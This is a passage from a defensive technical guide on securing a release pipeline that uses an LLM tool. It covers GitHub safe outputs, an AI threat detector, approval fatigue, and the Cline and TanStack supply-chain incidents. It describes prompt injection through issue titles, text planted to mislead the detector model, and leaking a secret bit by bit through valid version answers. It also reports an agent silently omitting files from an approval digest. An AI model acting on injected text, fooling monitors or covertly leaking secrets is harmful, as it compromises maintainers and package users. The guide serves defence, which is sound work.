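If any check fails, the job should stop and leave the decision to a maintainer rather than use a default value. If the code fell back to `patch` whenever it could not read the answer, an attacker could get a patch release by making the answer unreadable.

### GitHub's safe outputs

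GitHub Agentic Workflows implements much of this procedure in a feature called safe outputs, described in GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October. To post a comment, for example, the agent calls a tool that checks the request's format and adds the request to a file. A separate job with write permission later downloads the file, checks the requests again and carries out those that pass.

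Before contacting GitHub's servers, this second job follows a fixed order: it checks the format of each request and the number of requests, cleans the text, filters the links, confirms the target repository and resolves references to other items. If the agent has made more requests of one type than the maintainers allow, the job rejects all of them, including those within the limit.

Other failures stop only the affected request, so if the library's tool sent its notes and its release level as two requests, one could take effect without the other. GitHub lets one request depend on another, but the agent sets that dependency, so a manipulated agent could leave it out. Putting the notes and release level in a single request is safer.

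GitHub's *Safe Outputs* reference lists the available settings. Maintainers can restrict an agent to certain labels and can also block labels by pattern, such as those beginning with a symbol the project reserves for triggering workflows. GitHub suggests blocking for repositories with too many labels to list, but a blocklist is weaker because it misses any new dangerous label that doesn't fit the pattern. Another setting limits an agent's reviews to comments, so the agent can't approve a change whatever it returns. GitHub recommends this setting as the default for automated reviewers.

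The request type closest to the library's needs is `update-release`, which changes the description of an existing release. By default, an agent can use it once per run. But it works on published releases as well as drafts, and the agent can choose which release to change. GitHub lists settings that limit the number of updates and the repository, but none that limits the choice of release. A manipulated agent could therefore rewrite the notes of an old version, much as Google's example allowed changes to the wrong issue. The library's maintainers can prevent this by having their own third job, which saves the draft, choose the release.

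GitHub also removes control characters and hidden comments from the text of every request, and it can replace links to sites that the maintainers haven't approved. According to the specification, GitHub filters no domains until the maintainers list some, while the reference describes a list that allows GitHub's own domains from the start. Because the two documents differ on the default, maintainers should set the list explicitly.

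The word "safe" refers to the separation between requesting a change and making it. Some of the available requests are powerful, such as merging a pull request, approving a waiting workflow run or starting another workflow. If the maintainers allow the agent to start the release workflow, a manipulated agent can do so with a valid request.

### A second model as a checker

GitHub describes its filters for operations, content and secrets as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. An attacker can't get past such a filter with a persuasive argument, but can look for input that its rules miss. For example, the specification rates pattern-based detection of secrets as only moderately effective, because an unfamiliar or disguised secret may not fit any pattern.

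GitHub's threat detection runs after the agent's job and before the job that makes the changes. A language model examines the agent's output and any code changes, along with the workflow's instructions. It returns separate true-or-false verdicts on whether there is a prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious code change. GitHub blocks the output if any verdict is true or if the detection job itself fails.

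The AI detector can catch harmful content that no fixed pattern describes, such as a subtle backdoor. But it reads text that the attacker may have written, so the attacker can include instructions aimed at the detector. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misled the agent may mislead the detector too. Maintainers can choose another engine, though attacks that work on one model often work on others, as the public competition showed. They can also replace the model with ordinary scanners, or use both.

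Such judgements can be very sensitive to wording. In the GitLost leak, a single connecting word in the attacker's issue was enough to get past GitHub's guardrails, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).

Threat detection is still worth keeping where it can only block a change, because the deterministic checks remain if an attacker fools it. When maintainers have enabled automatic merging for an agent's pull requests, however, the detector can in effect waive a check. A warning holds back the merge and requires an independent review, but a clean verdict can let the change through without that review unless the repository's own rules require one.

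### How much a valid answer can reveal

If the tool has access to a secret, its answers can leak it even when they pass every check. An attacker who manipulates the tool can have it encode the secret in a series of proposals, with `patch`, `minor` and `major` standing for 0, 1 and 2, and then read the secret from those proposals because they are public.

A choice among n values carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among three levels carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per run. A random token of 40 letters and digits, with 62 possibilities for each character, contains

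40 × log₂ 62 ≈ 238.2 bits

After r runs, the attacker has seen one of 3^r possible sequences. To identify the token with certainty, 3^r must be at least 62^40, which gives

r ≥ 238.2 / 1.585 ≈ 150.3

The attacker therefore needs 151 runs. If the public can also see when a run fails its checks, failure becomes a fourth value. Each run then carries 2 bits, so 120 runs are enough.

How long this takes depends on who can start the tool. With one release a month, 151 runs take more than twelve years. But if the tool also previews the release level on every new version of an open pull request, a stranger can trigger 151 runs in a day or two. The attack also requires the secret to stay the same throughout. GitHub issues a new job token for each run, so an attacker can't collect one over several runs, but a stored key may last for years. If the maintainers replace the key every 100 runs, the attacker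 learns at most 158.5 bits of it and still has to guess the other 80 or so, which is not feasible.

A single 200-character description in the release notes can hold the whole token. The maintainers could prevent this by having code copy the descriptions from the pull requests' titles, so that the tool chooses only the order and categories of the entries. With 20 entries, the order alone can still carry log₂ 20!, or about 61 bits, which lets an attacker leak the token in four releases. Sorting the entries by number takes away the tool's choice of order, but the categories assigned to the 20 entries can still carry about 32 bits, enough to leak the token in eight releases.

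Typed output can slow such a leak, but the reliable protection is still to keep secrets away from the model, as the plain-call design does.

### Valid answers that are wrong

If the tool returns `patch` for a "clean-up" that removes a public function, the answer passes the format and allowlist checks, so the pipeline releases a breaking change as 2.4.2. A format check can't catch this error, because `patch` would be the correct answer for another release.

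Ordinary code can catch some of these errors by comparing the answer with other evidence. If the tool puts an entry under `breaking` but proposes a patch release, the job should stop. This catches accidental mistakes, but an attacker who controls the answer can make both fields agree. A better check uses evidence that the tool didn't produce. For many programming languages, existing programs can compare the public functions of two versions. If a function from 2.4.1 is missing from the new version, the code can reject any proposed release below `major`.

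Such a comparison still misses a function that keeps its name and inputs but returns a different result. The project's tests may reveal the difference, but only if a test covers that behaviour and the same pull request didn't change that test.

Code can confirm that every merged pull request appears exactly once in the release notes, which prevents the tool from leaving out a dangerous change. But code can't check whether "clean-up" is a fair description of a change, so the maintainer who reads the draft has to judge that.

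## What human approval adds

Many pipelines already have a point where a maintainer clicks "approve". The maintainer may be allowing the tool to run on an outsider's contribution, accepting the tool's output, or allowing the pipeline to publish. These approvals prevent different kinds of harm, and maintainers who have set up one can easily assume it covers the others.

### Starting, accepting and publishing

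When an outsider opens a pull request from a fork, GitHub may hold its workflows until a maintainer approves them. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises maintainers to inspect the changed files first, especially any workflow files. This approval keeps strangers from using the project's computing time, but it protects an LLM tool less, because the text that manipulates the model may be in the pull request's description rather than the changed files.

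Some runs also start without this approval. The Hacker News (2026) points out that a workflow using the `pull_request_target` trigger runs automatically, even though it may hold secrets and a token with write access. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, a default policy blocks this trigger from 2 December 2026 in public repositories that have no policy of their own. Since July, GitHub (2026) has also held malicious-looking runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them in a logged-in browser session, so a stolen access token should not be enough to approve them.

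Start approval adds delay. GitHub treats pull requests from its Copilot agent like those from outside contributors, but GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says administrators can turn the approval off because waiting for it slows down testing. The library's tool starts when a maintainer merges a pull request, so start approval doesn't apply to it. But if the tool's job opened its own pull request with the draft notes, the tests on that pull request would run only after someone with write access approved them, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026).

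A person who accepts the tool's output decides that the pipeline may use a draft, a label or a number. This review can catch mistakes, but it stops an attacker only if the tool cannot act without it. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a feature that lets agents suggest changes to issues and wait for a person to accept them. GitHub calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can skip the suggestion and make the change directly. GitHub also applies changes without review when the agent rates its own confidence as high, so an attacker who controls the agent can avoid review by having it claim high confidence. The library's maintainers avoid this problem by giving the job that contacts the model no write permission. They then spend a few minutes per release reading the output before accepting it.

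Requiring human approval before publication prevents the harm that is hardest to undo, since maintainers can't recall a version that other people's programs have already installed. With staged publishing on npm, the pipeline uploads the finished package to a queue, where a maintainer can download and inspect it before approving it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) confirms that this also works for pipelines that use trusted publishing. According to npm, approving a package requires a second login factor, but adding one to the queue doesn't. A manipulated pipeline can therefore stage a bad package but can't release it, unless the maintainers also let it publish directly. However, someone has to be available to approve every release, including an urgent security fix.

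### When an approval is informative

An approval is useful evidence only if the reviewer could have noticed a problem. The reviewer needs to see exactly what the pipeline will use, along with the source evidence, not just the tool's summary. They also need enough time and knowledge to judge it, and nothing may change between approval and use.

Agents' permission prompts often don't show what the person is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A release approval has the same weakness if the pipeline builds the package afterwards, because the maintainer is approving a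 package that doesn't exist yet.

Relying on the tool's summary is risky because people tend to favour changes that are explained well. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. Apart from correctness, participants favoured patches with clear explanations of how they fixed the problem. This is reasonable when the explanation is honest, but in the worst case an attacker has written it.

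The researchers then told participants that a person had written one patch and a model the other, although models had written both. Most participants ignored this, but there were signs that some tended to switch to the supposedly human patch. Some participants admitted the bias.

Labelling a draft as AI-written may not make people check it better either. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing Python code. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as written by a language model. Participants looked at those parts for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, but their eye movements showed no sign that they inspected them more thoroughly. The study did not measure whether they found more bugs.

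### What reviewers miss

People with relevant experience still overlook serious flaws. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of secretly planting vulnerabilities in code that people generate with ChatGPT. Among participants with programming and cybersecurity experience, 7 of 8 missed the vulnerabilities in one test and 10 of 13 missed them in the other. The groups were small, and using code from a chatbot is different from reviewing a stranger's pull request, so the results are only a rough warning.

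In a larger experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 participants reviewed a code change that contained two vulnerabilities. Those asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability than those given no special instructions. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the flaws in that change. A maintainer who approves releases may therefore benefit more from one pointed question than from a long checklist.

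### Approval fatigue

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily look closely at the actions it asks to take. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often let some kind of action, such as running a command, go ahead with little scrutiny. Among the others, 67% did, but the difference was not significant.

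Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to deployment settings without close review. The survey used self-reports from an unrepresentative sample and can't show what caused these differences.

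Tiredness is probably part of the explanation. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. In 80 of the reports of damaged files, users had turned the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains that such users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. At ten seconds each, 300 prompts would take 50 minutes.

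Defenders of human approval can reply that this is a reason to ask less often. If the tool can't publish anything or reach any secrets, it can work without prompts, and a person needs to approve only the irreversible step. A library that releases once a month would need twelve publishing approvals a year. This is a good answer to fatigue, but each approval then covers a month of changes, and none of these studies tested people who approve so rarely. Convenience features can also bring back a high volume of items to review. npm is introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer publish up to 100 package versions with a single second-factor check.

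### Changes between approval and use

Suppose a maintainer approves the library's release workflow on Monday and the pipeline runs it on Tuesday. The workflow file is unchanged, but someone has since edited a script it calls, so the pipeline runs code the maintainer never saw.

Hossen (2026) argues in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* that many approval systems have this gap because they record only one file or one command. A system can record a file by storing its digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. Hossen calls the repository files that a run is configured to read its authority set. An approval is sound if it records the content of every file in this set, and exact if it records those files and no others. An unsound approval can miss a relevant change, while one that is sound but not exact also expires when someone edits an irrelevant file.

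Hossen measured how often the gap occurs by searching GitHub for files that rely on others, such as deployment workflows, and tracing their references. This produced 20 cases, each with 2 to 44 files in the authority set. Hossen then examined up to 500 past commits in each repository, 5,251 in all. Of these, 542 changed a file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6%) did not change the approved file. A check on that file alone would have accepted all 296. An approval that covered the whole set would have needed renewal after all 542, or about one in ten of the commits examined.

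The 54.6% is a rough figure. One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also chose cases in which the approved file relied on others, so the study doesn't show how common such cases are. But one example shows the danger. On a local copy of a public repository, Hossen edited one line in a settings file, which lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The check on the approved policy file still passed, while a check on the full authority set failed.

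Hossen also tested whether agents could work out the set themselves by having OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code produce one combined digest of all the files a run depended on. In 59 of 62 runs, the digest covered every required file. But in two runs on a cloud deployment, Claude Code left out all 42 files that described what to deploy, and the resulting records did not show the omission. Newer models may be more consistent, but a manipulated agent could leave out the file an attacker wants to change. Hossen concludes that the approval system should compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify.

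The library has a simpler solution, because each release comes from one commit. If the pipeline runs the commit that the maintainer approved, rather than whatever the branch name points to by then, the approval covers every file in the repository. It doesn't cover third-party actions, packages from registries, the runner's software, or the tool's draft, which a model writes from pull-request descriptions. The pipeline should therefore record digests of the notes, the version number and the built package when the maintainer approves them, and the publishing job should check all three against those digests before using them.

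### Protected environments on GitHub

On GitHub, maintainers can enforce permission to publish through a protected environment, which can also withhold a secret until a reviewer approves the job. If the library's signing key exists only in an environment that requires this approval, no job can use the key without it.

According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, maintainers can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, who need only read access to the repository, and only one of them has to approve. A longer list therefore makes approval easier to get. By default, administrators can also bypass the rules, so the library's maintainers should turn that option off.

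Another setting stops people from approving runs they started. In a project with two maintainers, the one who did not merge the change would then have to approve the release. A sole maintainer who turned it on could not approve their own releases.

The maintainers can also restrict which branches may use the environment, but the "protected branches only" option allows every branch if the repository has no protected branches. For runs started by pull requests, GitHub used to check this restriction against the name of the contributor's branch instead of the reference that the run used. In *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub announced a correction from December 2025 to prevent unintended access to secrets.

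GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* says required reviewers are available for public repositories on all current plans, but not for private ones on the Free, Pro or Team plans. Environments don't isolate jobs that run on a project's own machines, and GitHub advises treating environment secrets there like any other secrets.

Even with the right settings, the reviewer approves a job rather than a package, so the pipeline should build the package before it asks for approval and show the package's digest, the notes and the version number on the page for that run. Maintainers can also connect outside services to an environment as extra rules. The job proceeds only when every rule has passed, so these services can block the job but can't replace the reviewer.

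### Five minutes with the release notes

Suppose the library's next release contains twelve merged pull requests and a maintainer has five minutes to approve it. That leaves 25 seconds per change, which is enough to compare a line in the release notes with a list of the functions that changed, but not to review the code again. A backdoor that the reviewer missed at the merge will almost certainly get past this check too. The maintainer should spend the five minutes on questions that need judgement and leave the rest to ordinary code.

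| Subject | Automatic check | Maintainer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes | Every merged pull request has exactly one entry, with no links or HTML | Whether each line describes its change fairly |
| Version number | No public function has disappeared in a patch or minor release | Whether a function that kept its name now behaves differently |
| Source code | The tests passed on the exact commit that the pipeline will release | Whether there was a good reason for any change to workflow or instruction files |
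| Package | The digest matches the one on the approval page | Whether this release should go out now |

The approval page should show the list of changed functions above the tool's draft, so that the maintainer sees the evidence before reading a persuasive description of it. The page can also include one direct question: does any change described as a fix or a clean-up alter something that other programs use? The experiment by Braz and colleagues tested security reviews, not release notes, but its result suggests that a specific question will direct attention better than a general request to check the draft.

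If a release has sixty changes, a five-minute review gives the maintainer only five seconds for each. The maintainers could release more often, or spread the work out by writing a line about each change when they merge it. If the five minutes run out before the maintainer has an answer, the release should wait. An urgent security fix can go out by itself as 2.4.2, so the maintainer can spend all five minutes on it.

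## Separating the tool from the job that publishes

A maintainer's approval protects a release only if nothing in the pipeline can publish without it. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, required a maintainer's approval for its production releases. In February 2026 someone published a version of its command-line program anyway, with a token that Cline's nightly test releases also used.

### The Cline release

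On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to triage new issues. They used Anthropic's Claude Code action, let anyone with a GitHub account start it and allowed Claude to run shell commands. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) points out that the workflow put each issue's title straight into the prompt. Anyone who opened an issue could therefore try to make Claude run commands on Cline's runner.

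According to its *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline had limited the agent's token so that it could read the code and write to issues but not push changes. The only other secret in the job was the key to Anthropic's service. Someone who looked only at these permissions would have expected, at worst, vandalised issues and a large bill.

But the agent's job ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, and GitHub's permissions list doesn't cover the cache. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cache entry, but this gave little protection because GitHub also discards old entries to make room for new ones.

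The nightly workflow restored its dependencies from that cache, looking them up by a name computed from the lock file, which lists the exact version of each dependency. The name describes what the entry should contain but does not verify its contents, so a job that saves different files under the same name can supply code to every later run that restores them.

The nightly workflow also held publishing credentials for npm and for two stores of editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Cline's production workflow didn't use the cache, but anyone who took the nightly credentials could publish a production version without going through that workflow or its approval. This was possible because the two stores' tokens cover all of a publisher's extensions, and because Cline published its nightly and production versions under the same npm package name.

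Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting feature and by email. Khan followed up three times, once by messaging Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

Cline then began to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. It checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, and concluded that the exposed one was gone. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

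At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 on npm. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later. In that time, users downloaded the unauthorised version roughly 4,000 times, according to the security company StepSecurity. That version contained the same program as the previous release, plus an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program users hadn't asked for. The attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

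### How much of the theft is confirmed

Khan demonstrated only the first step, using a copy of Cline's repository and Khan's own key to the model service. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the injected instruction in every test. Khan inferred the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files and from earlier research, in which the same cache weakness had led to several other disclosures. Khan took none of Cline's credentials.

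Somebody else may have got further. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly runs failed in an unusual way that matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published. Khan thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the intruder had used it.

Cline has confirmed that its triage workflow was vulnerable and that someone obtained a publishing token and used it to publish version 2.3.0. Its post-mortem says an attacker could have used an issue to get the token, but doesn't say that this attacker did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses "reportedly" for the prompt injection and lists the attacker as unknown. The agent is the most likely starting point, but the public record doesn't show how the token was stolen.

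Larger companies can have similar weaknesses. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes, with OpenAI's permission, a route that once led from the company's issue-labelling workflow towards the Codex npm package.

### Everything the publishing job consumes

Cline's maintainers had limited what the agent could do directly, but they also needed to restrict the publishing job's inputs. That job should not use anything that a job running the tool on untrusted text can write, directly or through other jobs.

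To apply this rule, maintainers can start at the publishing job and work backwards. They list everything it reads or runs, then every job that can write to those items, then everything those jobs read or run, and so on until they reach things that only maintainers can change. In Cline's case, the nightly publishing job read a cache, the triage job could write to that cache, and anyone could write the issue title that the triage job read. The chain had only three steps, but neither job's workflow file referred to the other.

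| What the publishing job consumes | How the tool's job could change it | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Caches | It saves an entry that a release run restores | Restore no caches in release runs |
| Build products | It alters a file that a later job picks up | Build on a fresh runner and compare digests |
| Dependencies | It edits the lock file | Have a maintainer review every change to that file |
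| Scripts and settings | It edits a file that the release workflow runs | Run only the commit that a maintainer approved |
| Tags and branch names | It points a familiar name at different code | Use the commit's full identifier |

Some of these inputs are dangerous even if the tool can't reach them. In spring 2026 an attacker published poisoned versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. *The Axios Supply Chain Attack* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how these versions reached the workflow in which OpenAI signed its macOS apps. The workflow referred to a dependency by a version tag that the dependency's owner could move, and it accepted new package versions as soon as they appeared. The workflow also had access to the signing certificate, although the attacker probably didn't obtain it. The registry removed the poisoned versions after about three hours, so a one-day wait before accepting new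 versions would have kept them out.

Vaughan recommends separate jobs for downloading dependencies, building the program and signing it, with secrets available only to the signing job. This keeps a malicious dependency away from the signing key. But the dependency can still alter the program during the build, and the signing job will then sign the altered program, so protecting the package also requires build inputs free of malicious code.

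Building releases without a cache adds little time. If the library's build takes five minutes longer without cached dependencies, twelve releases a year take one extra hour in total. Cline has since removed caches from all workflows that handle publishing credentials. The maintainers can keep using caches for ordinary tests, as long as nothing from those tests goes into a release.

Putting the tool and the publishing job in separate repositories isolates them more strongly, because GitHub doesn't share a cache between repositories. Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors had its own repository and publishing credentials, and the triage workflow never exposed them. Maintainers who want an agent with a shell could run it in a second repository that has no credential for the first. Copying the agent's output across would be a small nuisance, but it would make the connection between the repositories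 easy to see.

### Publishing identities that last for one run

The person who published Cline 2.3.0 used a token that Cline thought it had deleted eight days earlier. Trusted publishing, which Cline adopted afterwards, removes the need to store such a token. GitHub (2025) introduced it for npm in July 2025, and PyPI, the Python registry, already had it.

The maintainers first tell the registry which repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives the publishing job a signed statement of its identity, called an OIDC token. The job sends this token to the registry, which verifies GitHub's signature and checks the details against what the maintainers registered. If they match, the registry accepts the upload. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) explains that PyPI exchanges the OIDC token for a short-lived upload token. A standard action handles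 the exchange, so most maintainers never see it.

Publishing with a short-lived identity token leaves no long-lived publishing token for an attacker to steal and use later, or for the maintainers to overlook when replacing credentials. But it doesn't help against an attacker whose code is already running in the publishing job, because that code can also request or copy the identity token. On GitHub, a job needs the `id-token: write` permission to obtain one. The maintainers should give this permission only to the publishing job, and that job shouldn't run tests or install dependencies.

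Maintainers can also register a protected environment with npm, along with the repository and workflow file. Other jobs in the same file then can't publish unless they run in that environment, whose rules the maintainers control.

The registry's own check can also fail. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw that exposed more than 1,500 packages. The library's maintainers can't inspect npm's check, so they have good reason to require a person's approval after it.

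### Valid attestations on malicious packages

When a public project uses trusted publishing, npm also attaches a provenance attestation, a signed record of which pipeline built the package from which source. This makes it harder to pass off a package built elsewhere as the project's own. But a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, produced 84 malicious package versions with valid attestations.

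The attack began with a TanStack workflow, not an LLM. The workflow measured how each pull request would change the size of the built code, and to do this it ran the contributor's code with access to the main repository's cache. The workflow's author had seen the danger and put that code in a separate job, meant to have only read permission. But Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), the TanStack maintainers' account, explains that GitHub saves caches with a different, internal token, so read-only permissions don't stop a job from saving to the cache.

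An outsider's pull request left a poisoned entry in the cache at 11:29 UTC on 11 May. Two minutes later, the outsider had removed all changes from the pull request and closed it. Nearly eight hours after that, a maintainer merged someone else's harmless fix. The merge started the release workflow, which restored the poisoned entry.

TanStack's release job installed dependencies, ran the tests and published on one runner, so from the start it had permission to obtain a publishing identity. The attacker's code took that identity from the runner's memory and uploaded packages directly to npm. The tests had failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step and GitHub recorded the run as a failure. The same thing happened in a second run. Within six minutes, 42 TanStack packages had two malicious versions each.

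An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes later. TanStack could not withdraw most of the packages itself because npm doesn't allow this when other packages depend on them, and waiting for npm delayed their removal by hours. The malware collected credentials from the computers that installed it and used those credentials to republish other packages. It spread to more than 170 packages, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build security. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attack reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

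The attestations on the malicious packages named the correct repository, workflow and branch, because the packages did come from TanStack's release workflow. The attestations didn't cover whether that workflow had run only the code TanStack intended.

SLSA defines levels of assurance for builds. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the record of where it came from. npm's attestations meet this level. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't poison another's cache and no build can reach the signing key. SLSA said the platform that built the TanStack packages didn't meet Level 3's requirements, responding to several reports that had credited the packages with Level 3 attestations. It added that a platform meeting those requirements would have blocked this route.

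On GitHub, maintainers can currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow controlled by somebody else, whom they then have to trust. Level 3 also wouldn't detect a backdoor that a maintainer had merged, since the platform would build the code it received.

A user who required TanStack's packages to come from TanStack's own workflow would still have accepted the malicious ones. The same rule can help against a stolen token, because an attacker who publishes from another computer can't produce an attestation from the project's pipeline. It would not have helped with Cline 2.3.0, because Cline didn't yet attach attestations, so users had no reason to expect one.

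These two runs would have published nothing if TanStack had put the publishing identity in a separate job that ran only after the tests passed and that didn't restore the cache or run the project's code. But Linsley considers it luck that the tests failed. A more careful attacker could have altered the package without breaking the tests, and the separate job would then have published it. Stopping that attacker also requires building the package without the poisoned cache.

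### What npm and GitHub have changed since

TanStack disabled its caches and removed the trigger that had let the pull request in. According to *After cyberattacks* (Masiero, 2026), TanStack also pinned all actions to exact commits and planned to let only core maintainers change workflows. GitHub, which owns npm, changed several defaults over the following months.

| Change in 2026 | Effect | Remaining gap |
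|---|---|---|
| Read-only cache for runs that outsiders can start (June) | Would have closed the cache route in both the Cline and TanStack cases | Runs that start from a push, on a schedule or by hand can still write |
| Checkout action refuses forks' code in risky runs (June) | Blocks TanStack's entry point | Maintainers can switch it off |
| Staged publishing on npm (May) | A person with a second login factor must approve the package | Maintainers have to choose it |
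| Install scripts off by default in npm version 12 (announced in June) | Would have stopped the script in Cline 2.3.0 from running automatically | Malicious code can run when the user starts the program |

The cache restriction is the most relevant to the two attacks, but GitHub doesn't apply it to the library's tool, which runs after a merge. If the tool is an agent with a shell, an outsider's description could still lead it to poison the default branch's cache, much as GitHub issues in Cline's repository could have.

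GitHub added the checkout restriction in version 7 of the action (GitHub, 2026) and has also added it to older versions. The restriction does not protect against text written by strangers.

Since these changes, attackers have used trusted publishing to release malicious packages. On 28 August 2026, an attacker released ten malicious versions of a package with about 671,000 downloads a month. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, any GitHub user could start the project's release workflow by commenting on a pull request. The workflow then ran the contributor's code in a job that could obtain the publishing identity, so the attacker didn't need a cache. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) confirms that all ten versions had valid provenance. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER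 Campaign*, reported another such package in September.

Linsley had complained that trusted publishing involved no review of each release. Staged publishing, which npm made generally available eleven days after the TanStack attack, addresses that gap. Maintainers can limit a workflow's identity to staging, and npm then rejects that workflow's attempts to publish directly. Since September, new identities can only stage packages unless the maintainers also allow direct publishing, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). npm also disables the approval button until it has scanned the package for malware.

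If TanStack had limited its identity to staging, the attacker's 84 versions would have gone into a queue, where a maintainer who hadn't meant to release anything would probably have noticed them. A single altered package on the day of a planned release would have been harder to notice, because the maintainer would have expected to see that package in the queue.

### Test releases under another name

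Many projects publish a test version every night, when maintainers don't want to be up to approve it, so the nightly workflow often has the weakest protection. If it publishes under the same package name as the production releases, they are no better protected than the nightly ones.

Khan advised Cline to publish nightly versions as a separate npm package, with credentials that work only for that package. An attacker who took over the nightly workflow could then harm only the people who had chosen to test nightly versions. On the two extension stores, where tokens belong to a publisher, the project would also need a separate publisher account.

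npm now lets maintainers register several publishing identities for one package, so that stable and test releases can use different workflows. This is convenient, but it doesn't replace a separate name. GitHub points out that the identities never restrict one another, and npm accepts a release that matches any of them. Each identity specifies a repository, a workflow and an environment, but apparently not which versions it may publish. If the library's nightly workflow could publish directly under the library's name, a manipulated nightly run could release 2.4.2 to everyone.

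With a separate name, testers have to install a different package and switch back later. A project that can't accept this can stage its nightly versions under the main name and approve only those that somebody wants to test.

### A job layout for the library

The library's maintainers can divide the work into two workflows. The first runs the tool and ends with a draft. The second builds and publishes the release, and takes nothing from the first except what a maintainer has read and decided to use.

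```
NOTES WORKFLOW: starts on a merge, reads strangers' text

  Collect pull requests --> Call the model --> Check answer, save draft

|

v
                Maintainer reads the draft and commits the version number

|

v
RELEASE WORKFLOW: a maintainer starts it, restores no caches

  Build and test the approved commit --> Stage the package on npm

|

v
           Maintainer compares the digests and approves with a second factor
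```

The three jobs in the notes workflow keep the narrow permissions the maintainers have already given them. The release workflow reads the version number from the approved commit, so it never receives the tool's answer as data.

The build job needs only the `contents: read` permission. It starts on a fresh runner, downloads the exact dependencies in the lock file, runs the tests and records the package's digest. Dependencies can run code in this job, so it holds no publishing identity or signing key.

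The staging job has `id-token: write` and uses an environment that accepts only the default branch. It takes the finished package, checks it against the digest from the build job and uploads it, without installing anything or running the project's scripts. Its npm identity can only stage packages, so an attacker who controlled this job couldn't release 2.4.2 without a maintainer's second factor.

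npm shows a digest for each staged package. The maintainer compares it with the one that the build job recorded, checks that the version number is the one they committed and approves the package. They then publish the draft notes by hand. A library with only one maintainer can use this layout too, because the person who started the workflow may also approve the package.

The maintainers have to keep the two workflows separate as the project grows. Restoring the cache to speed up the build, or letting the notes workflow start the release automatically, would reconnect the tool to the publishing job. Either change takes only a few lines in a workflow file, so a maintainer should trace the publishing job's inputs again before merging it.

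For an important release, a maintainer can also build the approved commit on another computer and compare the result with the staged package. SLSA recommends independent rebuilding because a poisoned cache on GitHub doesn't affect a build elsewhere. The comparison works only if the same source always produces an identical package, which many projects have to arrange first. It also can't reveal a malicious dependency, since both builds would include it.

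## Relying on an outside model service

The library's two workflows keep the tool away from publishing, but the notes workflow still depends on a company that the maintainers don't control. Even without an attacker, that company can have an outage, refuse a request, change its terms or withdraw a model.

### The path of one request

When the library's script asks for draft notes, it usually calls a client library, a package that puts the text into the provider's format, adds the key and sends the request. The request may then pass through an intermediary, such as a gateway that connects a company to several providers. The provider runs the model and returns the answer by the same route.

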